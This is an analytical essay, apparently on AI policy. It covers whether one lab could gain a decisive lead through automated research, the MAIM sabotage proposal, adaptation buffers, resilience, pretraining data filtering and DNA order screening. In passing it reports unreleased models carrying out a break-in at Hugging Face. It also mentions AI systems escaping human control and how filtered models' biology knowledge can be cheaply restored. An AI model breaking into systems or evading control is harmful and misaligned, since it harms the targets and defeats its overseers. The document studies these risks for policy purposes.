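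Public models show no sign yet that any project is pulling away. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place. Google was closer to the frontier than at any time since February, although it had found no significant acceleration in its own research. So automation was not yet deciding which company led, at least among released models.

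Automation may also speed up some parts of AI research much more than others. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models for METR on tasks relevant to AI research (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding, where a computer can check the result, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

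This matters because the slow parts of a job limit the speed of the whole. If AI can speed up a fraction a of the work by a factor of m, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − a) + a/m).

Suppose coding and experiments take 70% of researchers' time and AI makes them ten times as fast. Research as a whole would then be 2.7 times as fast. Even if AI did that 70% instantly, research would be only 3.3 times as fast, as long as people still had to choose what to try and interpret the results at their old speed. METR did not find a bottleneck at Anthropic, but that doesn't rule out this kind of limit, which matters only once the other work is very fast.

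Forecasts based on test results may also exaggerate what models do in practice, because real work is messier than a test. Forecasters often measure the longest task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's tests with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. The extrapolated tasks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's, and Naam finds that the gap is growing.

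### Models that never leave the company

Public rankings would not reveal a company's lead if it kept its best model internal. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Her account relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources. Many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely, and some are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use or stop training them.

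If a company keeps an AI model internal, the public can't use it, so followers can't use it to help with their research. Rivals also can't distil it, because they never see its answers. In Kokotajlo's model, the company's ideas then speed up only its own research instead of everyone's, so doubling its research speed is more likely to lengthen its lead.

The company's security would probably not stop a capable state from stealing its technology. Aschenbrenner most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research, though the thief would need a great deal of computing power to run many copies.

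Other developers can also reproduce the model through their own research, especially if they know what it can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Every rival learned from the proof that a model can do such work, much as they had learned from GPT-3 that making language models larger was worthwhile. A company that wanted to hide how far ahead it was would have to give up results like this one.

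It would also give up revenue. Mills describes one proposed solution, in which companies use their strongest models to make products for business, science and mathematics without giving customers access to the models. A finished proof or drug design gives rivals much less to train on than millions of answers do. But if customers could ask for almost anything, the product would be an ordinary AI service, and competitors could train their own models on its answers.

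An unreleased model can still harm people through its own actions. Unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that its responsibility includes its own use of its models.

### Whether the leader would escape

Katzke and Futerman think a gradual lead is unlikely to become decisive. Rival states would see that they were losing and could spy on the leader or attack it long before it could dominate them. The benefits of gradual progress would also spread across borders, so a state could stay competitive without being at the forefront. Katzke and Futerman think the leader would need an extremely rapid leap in ability to gain a decisive lead, and that this leap might come from automated research.

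Christiano took a similar view in the 2014 discussion. He agreed that a very fast change could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised everyone else. For example, if AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% of them. He thought this unlikely, because people would probably see such a change coming and adjust their spending.

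Christiano calculated in 2014 that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have only a modest fraction of world output, about $10 trillion, even if it became 10,000 times as productive. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to The News International, so it would need to become only about 50 times as productive to reach $10 trillion. The comparison is rough, because this spending is not all for AI research and rivals are spending heavily too. Still, one company now starts much closer to that level than anyone did in 2014.

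The performance effect can also let the leader pull ahead when everyone has the same ideas, because the leader has more computing power. But several companies now have enormous computing budgets, and public rankings suggest that their models are close. It would be plausible for one company to pull away if it had an internal doubling that lasted for years, stayed secret and had no equivalent at other companies. The evidence from Anthropic covers about one year and does not show whether OpenAI's research has sped up as much.

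### Whether rivals would see it coming and respond

Katzke and Futerman also argue that a state could hardly hide a project to build superintelligence, because its rivals could monitor energy use, data centres, supply chains and the activities of researchers. Rivals that could also spy on the project would keep pace with it, and those that couldn't might attack it. The state would avoid both outcomes only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, were misled by it, or expected to win the race themselves.

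The project would probably be visible, but a rival couldn't tell by looking at a data centre what was running in it. The same chips can serve customers, train a model or run thousands of automated researchers, and the building may look the same whichever they are doing. Rivals could learn more from people. Soviet scientists inferred that the American bomb programme existed when prominent physicists stopped publishing, and companies that "go quiet" would give a similar signal. More than two dozen people discussed unreleased models with a journalist, revealing that the models existed and were powerful, but apparently not how to build them.

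A rival that knew about the project could try to copy it, but it would need enough chips. It could also try to steal the methods, but they would go out of date sooner if research were faster. Key ideas from the wartime bomb programmes took between two months and two years to reach Moscow. If research ran ten times as fast as before, the leader would make progress during such a delay that would previously have taken between 20 months and 20 years. Kokotajlo's corrected argument doesn't remove this advantage, because his mistake was about shared progress, not the speed of spies. Stealing the weights of an automated researcher would help a rival much more, because the rival could then make new discoveries itself.

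Sabotage has the least historical support. The United States did not attack the Soviet bomb programme during its four-year monopoly, and Israel has attacked nuclear sites only in countries without nuclear weapons. A state that bombed data centres in the United States or China would risk nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman reply that a state might consider a limited attack, perhaps by hacking, less dangerous than letting a rival dominate it permanently. They add that strict security would probably concentrate a project in fewer places, making it easier to destroy in a single attack. Some strategists want to make the threat of sabotage a declared policy. That policy would work only if governments recognised a dangerous project in time, which is difficult when even METR is uncertain how to interpret what it saw inside Anthropic.

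Mainly powerful states and very rich companies could make any of these responses. A university or a small country could see a leader pulling away but be unable to do anything about it. Kokotajlo expected many of the leader's rivals to join forces, leaving two or three coalitions of almost equal strength. No coalition would have a decisive strategic advantage over the others, but together they could be far ahead of everyone else.

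## Preventing spread or preparing for it: the competing proposals

Developers and governments have often delayed the spread of a dangerous AI capability but have rarely stopped it. Some writers on AI policy want controls strong enough to keep the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists and criminals for as long as possible. Others expect such controls to fail and would rather spend the effort on making society less vulnerable. The choice between these approaches depends largely on how many people could misuse a capability and how much harm one of them could do.

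### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He hypothesises that the urn contains at least one black ball, so that if technology keeps advancing, some capability will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless states become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

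Bostrom imagines that Szilard had discovered an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion, using only glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have explained the danger to colleagues without spreading the secret. A ban on nuclear physics would have led people to guess at the reason, and scientists abroad would have found the method independently. Sooner or later millions of people would have been able to destroy a city, and a few would have done it out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity. Bostrom calls people who would cause such destruction even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

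A little arithmetic shows why numbers matter so much. If N actors each have a chance p of using a weapon in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

For 1,000 actors who each have a 0.1% chance, that is 63% a year. For ten such actors it is 1%.

The formula assumes that the actors decide independently, that nobody can stop them, and that all of them are equally able to carry out an attack. If all 1,000 rely on the same faulty instructions, they will all fail. If defenders stop nine attempts in ten, the yearly chance of a successful attack falls to 9.5%, and it falls by the same amount if only 100 of the 1,000 have the necessary skill. If a few actors are determined and the rest harmless, the risk is at least as high as it would be if all were equally willing, provided the average willingness is the same.

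Wide access is therefore fatal only if a single success is catastrophic and defences are poor. Bostrom similarly thinks that most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but that civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years if the same effort produced a disease that killed billions.

Nick Bostrom considers secrecy "at best a stopgap", since others can rediscover what one group hides. He argues that a general solution would require states to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. To illustrate, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones that AI monitors continuously. He estimates that it would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

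The obvious objection is that a government with such a surveillance system could crush all opposition, which might itself be a catastrophe. Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks because he thinks people already know them. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, only that nobody should be confident it is false. He also accepts that a vulnerability can close once protection becomes affordable. He therefore thinks even a little extra time can help, and recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which people who would never accept the surveillance can also support.

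### Denial for terrorists, sabotage between states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes one policy toward terrorists and another toward great powers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. To keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, they propose that governments track advanced chips, companies secure their models' weights, and developers build in safeguards against models helping with attacks.

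Great powers can make or buy what they need, so something else has to restrain them. The proposal is a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage any rival project that threatens to dominate them. They would begin with hacking and could, if necessary, bomb data centres. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens punishment after an attack, MAIM threatens to disable the project before it succeeds. The clearest trigger would be fully automated AI research. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that sabotage is feasible because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

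Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reduces the prediction to three claims, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur:

1. China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence (70% likely).
2. If so, China would delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage (60%).
3. The United States would then back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

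Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that the system would work as described. They are one analyst's judgement, but they are a useful reminder that the theory depends on all three claims being true.

Rivals would first have to know what to sabotage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that spies can count chips and data centres more easily than spot a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1, for example, surprised senior American officials. A government might lose everything by missing a breakthrough, or accidentally start a war by mistaking a new cloud service for a superintelligence project.

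MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that automated research arrives gradually, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can deter too. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks it would retaliate against, yet no one has used one to take down its power grid. They also expect a project to need months or years to get from automated research to superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. However, METR had difficulty interpreting what it saw inside Anthropic, which supports MIRI's worry.

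MIRI also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably hit only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race itself, and that delay is still useful because it makes a determined rival spend money on protection and reveal its intentions. They are right that a race would be dangerous without MAIM, but that does not show that announcing a policy of sabotage would make it safer.

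The two parts of the strategy also conflict over security. Keeping weights from terrorists requires strong defences, but rivals can deter a project only if they can watch it and break into it. Delaney notes that anyone who wants MAIM to work should not seek the highest of RAND's five security levels. An intermediate level might keep out criminals and still let in the best intelligence agencies. But an agency that can get in to damage a model may be able to copy it instead.

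Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* concludes that MAIM lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence effective. Critics have proposed alternatives. MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at chip production or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor, and accept that this would delay some of AI's benefits. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the AI industry better able to survive an attack, so that rivals would gain less by launching one. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests mutual restraint and reassurance instead of threats of preventive war.

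### Using the time before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, agrees in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that AI could help terrorists cause mass deaths, but argues that trying to keep it from them indefinitely would be ineffective and oppressive. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. Governments can find the enormous computing clusters that frontier models need, but a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, becomes cheaper every year.

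Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on any given AI capability would likewise have to cover more and more people and would become less effective.

Toner therefore wants governments to treat the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an adaptation buffer. In her account, the buffer opens when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and closes when the capability becomes widely available. Suppose people foresee it F months before any model has it, it spreads L months after that, and a defence takes D months to build. The defence is ready in time if

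F + L ≥ D.

If open models follow after four months, a three-year programme to protect hospitals must begin 32 months before the capability first appears. Doubling the lag to eight months would reduce that only to 28 months. When lags are this short, better forecasting can add far more time than a slightly longer delay. Toner supports both approaches, through a modest delay before open release and tests that measure how much models help people with dangerous tasks.

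Against hacking, governments could use the buffer to:

- warn the operators of power, water and other vital services about the attacks they will soon face, and help them change how they work;
- encourage software companies to put defences built with the newest models into common products before attackers get similar models;
- plan how the economy would recover from a major attack.

Preparations for biological attacks could include screening DNA purchases, developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. Toner offers these as examples, not as expert advice. Project Glasswing was a buffer of this kind and lasted about twenty weeks.

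Toner admits that the strategy could fail if AI advances too fast, or if somebody finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much more dangerous. She also limits the argument to misuse by people, and is less hopeful that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

Many people in the two camps disagree less than they seem to. Toner interprets Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to keep dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely, but finds that others who call for nonproliferation often want to delay its spread by a year or two. They still disagree with Toner about how much surveillance and restriction a longer buffer would justify.

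### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give a systematic way to look for defences. They trace how a capability is developed, spreads and is used, leading to an initial harm and then to wider damage. Their examples include a fraudulent email that tricks a company's staff and a terrorist attack on vital infrastructure. Most AI policy tries to change what developers build or who gets it, while adaptation means accepting both as given and intervening later. They compare this with climate policy, in which cutting emissions and building flood defences are separate tasks.

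| Type of measure | What it reduces | Fraudulent email | Attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Attempts | Make staff contact details hard to find | Detect intruders sooner, prosecute across borders |
| Defence | Successful attempts | Train staff, flag suspicious messages, limit access to sensitive files | Use AI to defend networks, share warnings |
| Remedy | Damage after a success | Plant false documents among the real ones | Keep spare systems, plan rapid repairs, compensate victims |

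The effects of avoidance, defence and remedy multiply. If avoidance halves the number of attempted attacks, defence halves the share that succeed and remedy halves the damage from each success, expected damage falls to an eighth. None of these measures has to be perfect or depends on knowing which model the attacker used. This is less reassuring when one successful attack could kill millions, because a remedy may come too late. Bernardi and colleagues present their measures as illustrations and do not claim to have shown that any of them works.

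### Resilience instead of extraordinary powers

Kapoor and Narayanan go further than Toner in objecting to restriction. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. They say three features make an intervention more extraordinary: it acts on predicted harm rather than harm that has happened, it restricts people other than those who would do the harm, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

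They wrote while the June 2026 executive order on testing was still a rumour, but the later letter to Anthropic has all three features. It was a private order to a company whose models had failed a safeguard test but had not been used in an attack.

They object on practical grounds that nonproliferation is "brittle" because it depends on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it, leaving a society that had relied on it with few other defences. Maintaining it would require ever stronger powers, perhaps including limits on open models, licences for each release and restrictions on where researchers may travel. Nuclear controls were also burdensome, they note, but could work by restricting a scarce material. They ask supporters of extraordinary action to say in advance how far they would go.

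Kapoor and Narayanan think the history of computer security favours resilience. For years, free tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match, for example by feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until it crashes. Attackers could use these tools too, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems. Companies responded to the early internet worms by improving their software, issuing repairs faster and paying people to report flaws. Governments did not restrict computers in response. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful and that teenagers were able to bring down major websites.

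A weakness of the comparison is that the older tools mostly found flaws, whereas Anthropic worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into working attacks. When attackers can build an attack within two days of a repair becoming public, having the same tool helps a defender only if customers install the repair almost immediately. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are in real danger, and that restricting access to advanced models may help in the short run.

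They also explain that governments have neglected resilience because it needs new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, local bodies and companies, while a president can restrict an AI company with one order. This is a serious difficulty for their own proposal, which won't protect anyone unless someone pays for it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives governments a selfish reason to pay. Jackson argues that a country's long-run advantage depends on what it gains from AI minus what it loses to accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that copes well with these problems may overtake one with better models.

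### When defenders are slower than attackers

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that resilience works less well against engineered pathogens, because defence is much slower than attack. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a new vaccine has to be designed, tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time. An outbreak that began with 100 infections and doubled every five days would reach about 105 million infections in 100 days if nothing slowed it. Giving defenders the same AI as the attacker would speed up vaccine design, but not necessarily trials or manufacturing.

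This is the strongest argument for restricting access, but it applies only to models that help people make pathogens. Even for those models, some defences don't have to wait for a vaccine. Masks and clean air work against unidentified diseases, and early detection means fewer people are infected when the response begins. In the example, detecting the outbreak 20 days sooner would mean responding when it was a sixteenth of the size.

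Kapoor and Narayanan add that, besides information, a biological attacker must obtain materials, use specialised equipment and have practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can make each of these steps harder without controlling AI. The reply is fair, but it will weaken if models get better at teaching practical skills, and it applies less to a group that already has a trained biologist.

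### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Because users can strip most safeguards from an open-weight model, some researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models of 6.9 billion parameters. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the main training text by dropping every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. Filtering increased the computing needed by less than 1%, even with a more careful method that used a second AI model to check suspicious documents.

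The filtered models did much worse on questions about weapons-related biology that is harmless in itself, but no worse on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by methods applied after the main training.

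That was a large improvement on very weak protection. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the filtering would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who had the right texts and knew how to train a model. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who combined further training with search.

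Maiwald and colleagues studied specialised biological models, which developers usually release openly. A protein language model learns to fill in missing parts of a protein's sequence, and researchers can use it to predict how a mutation will affect the protein. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on data that included viral proteins and some on data with those proteins filtered out. Filtering worked better on larger models. Increasing model size improved the filtered models' predictions of mutation effects in viral proteins only 36% as much as it improved the unfiltered models' predictions. For other proteins, the figure was 99%.

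Most of the average loss in performance was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Filtering made almost no difference to predictions about mutations in the family that includes influenza, which is a serious gap. Training the largest model on the missing sequences restored its performance for about $80 at most. The cost rose three to six times for a model about five times as large. If that continued, undoing the filter on a model a hundred times larger than that might cost about $10,000, which a small group could afford.

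Filtering can therefore stop someone who downloads a model and asks it for help, but it will barely slow a competent group. Once such a group publishes a copy with the missing knowledge restored, filtering no longer protects against unskilled people either. Some developers already filter voluntarily. The makers of Evo 2, an open model of DNA, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. But the method depends on every major developer of open models doing the same, and it probably suits some dangers better than others. GLM-5.3 became good at hacking by practising tasks after its main training, so removing documents about hacking would not have prevented that.

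### Controls on DNA and other materials

Controls on the later steps of an attack work regardless of which AI model the attacker used. Someone with the design for a virus still has to obtain its genetic material, and many laboratories order DNA from companies that make it. These companies can compare each order with known dangerous sequences, check who the customer is and refuse suspicious orders. Bostrom goes further, proposing that a few closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA, instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it. Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan also recommend screening, and Sytsma's model of failing AI controls leads to similar advice. The case for screening rests mainly on reasoning, as none of them offers evidence that it stops a determined buyer.

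Even if each company's screening catches 90% of dangerous orders, a buyer who tries ten companies has a 65% chance that at least one will fill the order. Reporting refusals to other companies and the police would make screening much stronger, because the first refusal could then end the attempt. Screening is much weaker if one company doesn't do it at all, or if an AI model can help the buyer disguise the sequence. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, which would reveal such gaps before an attacker found them.

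Few people have any reason to buy the enriched uranium that inspectors guard, but DNA suppliers serve ordinary researchers every day, so their checks have to let almost every order through.
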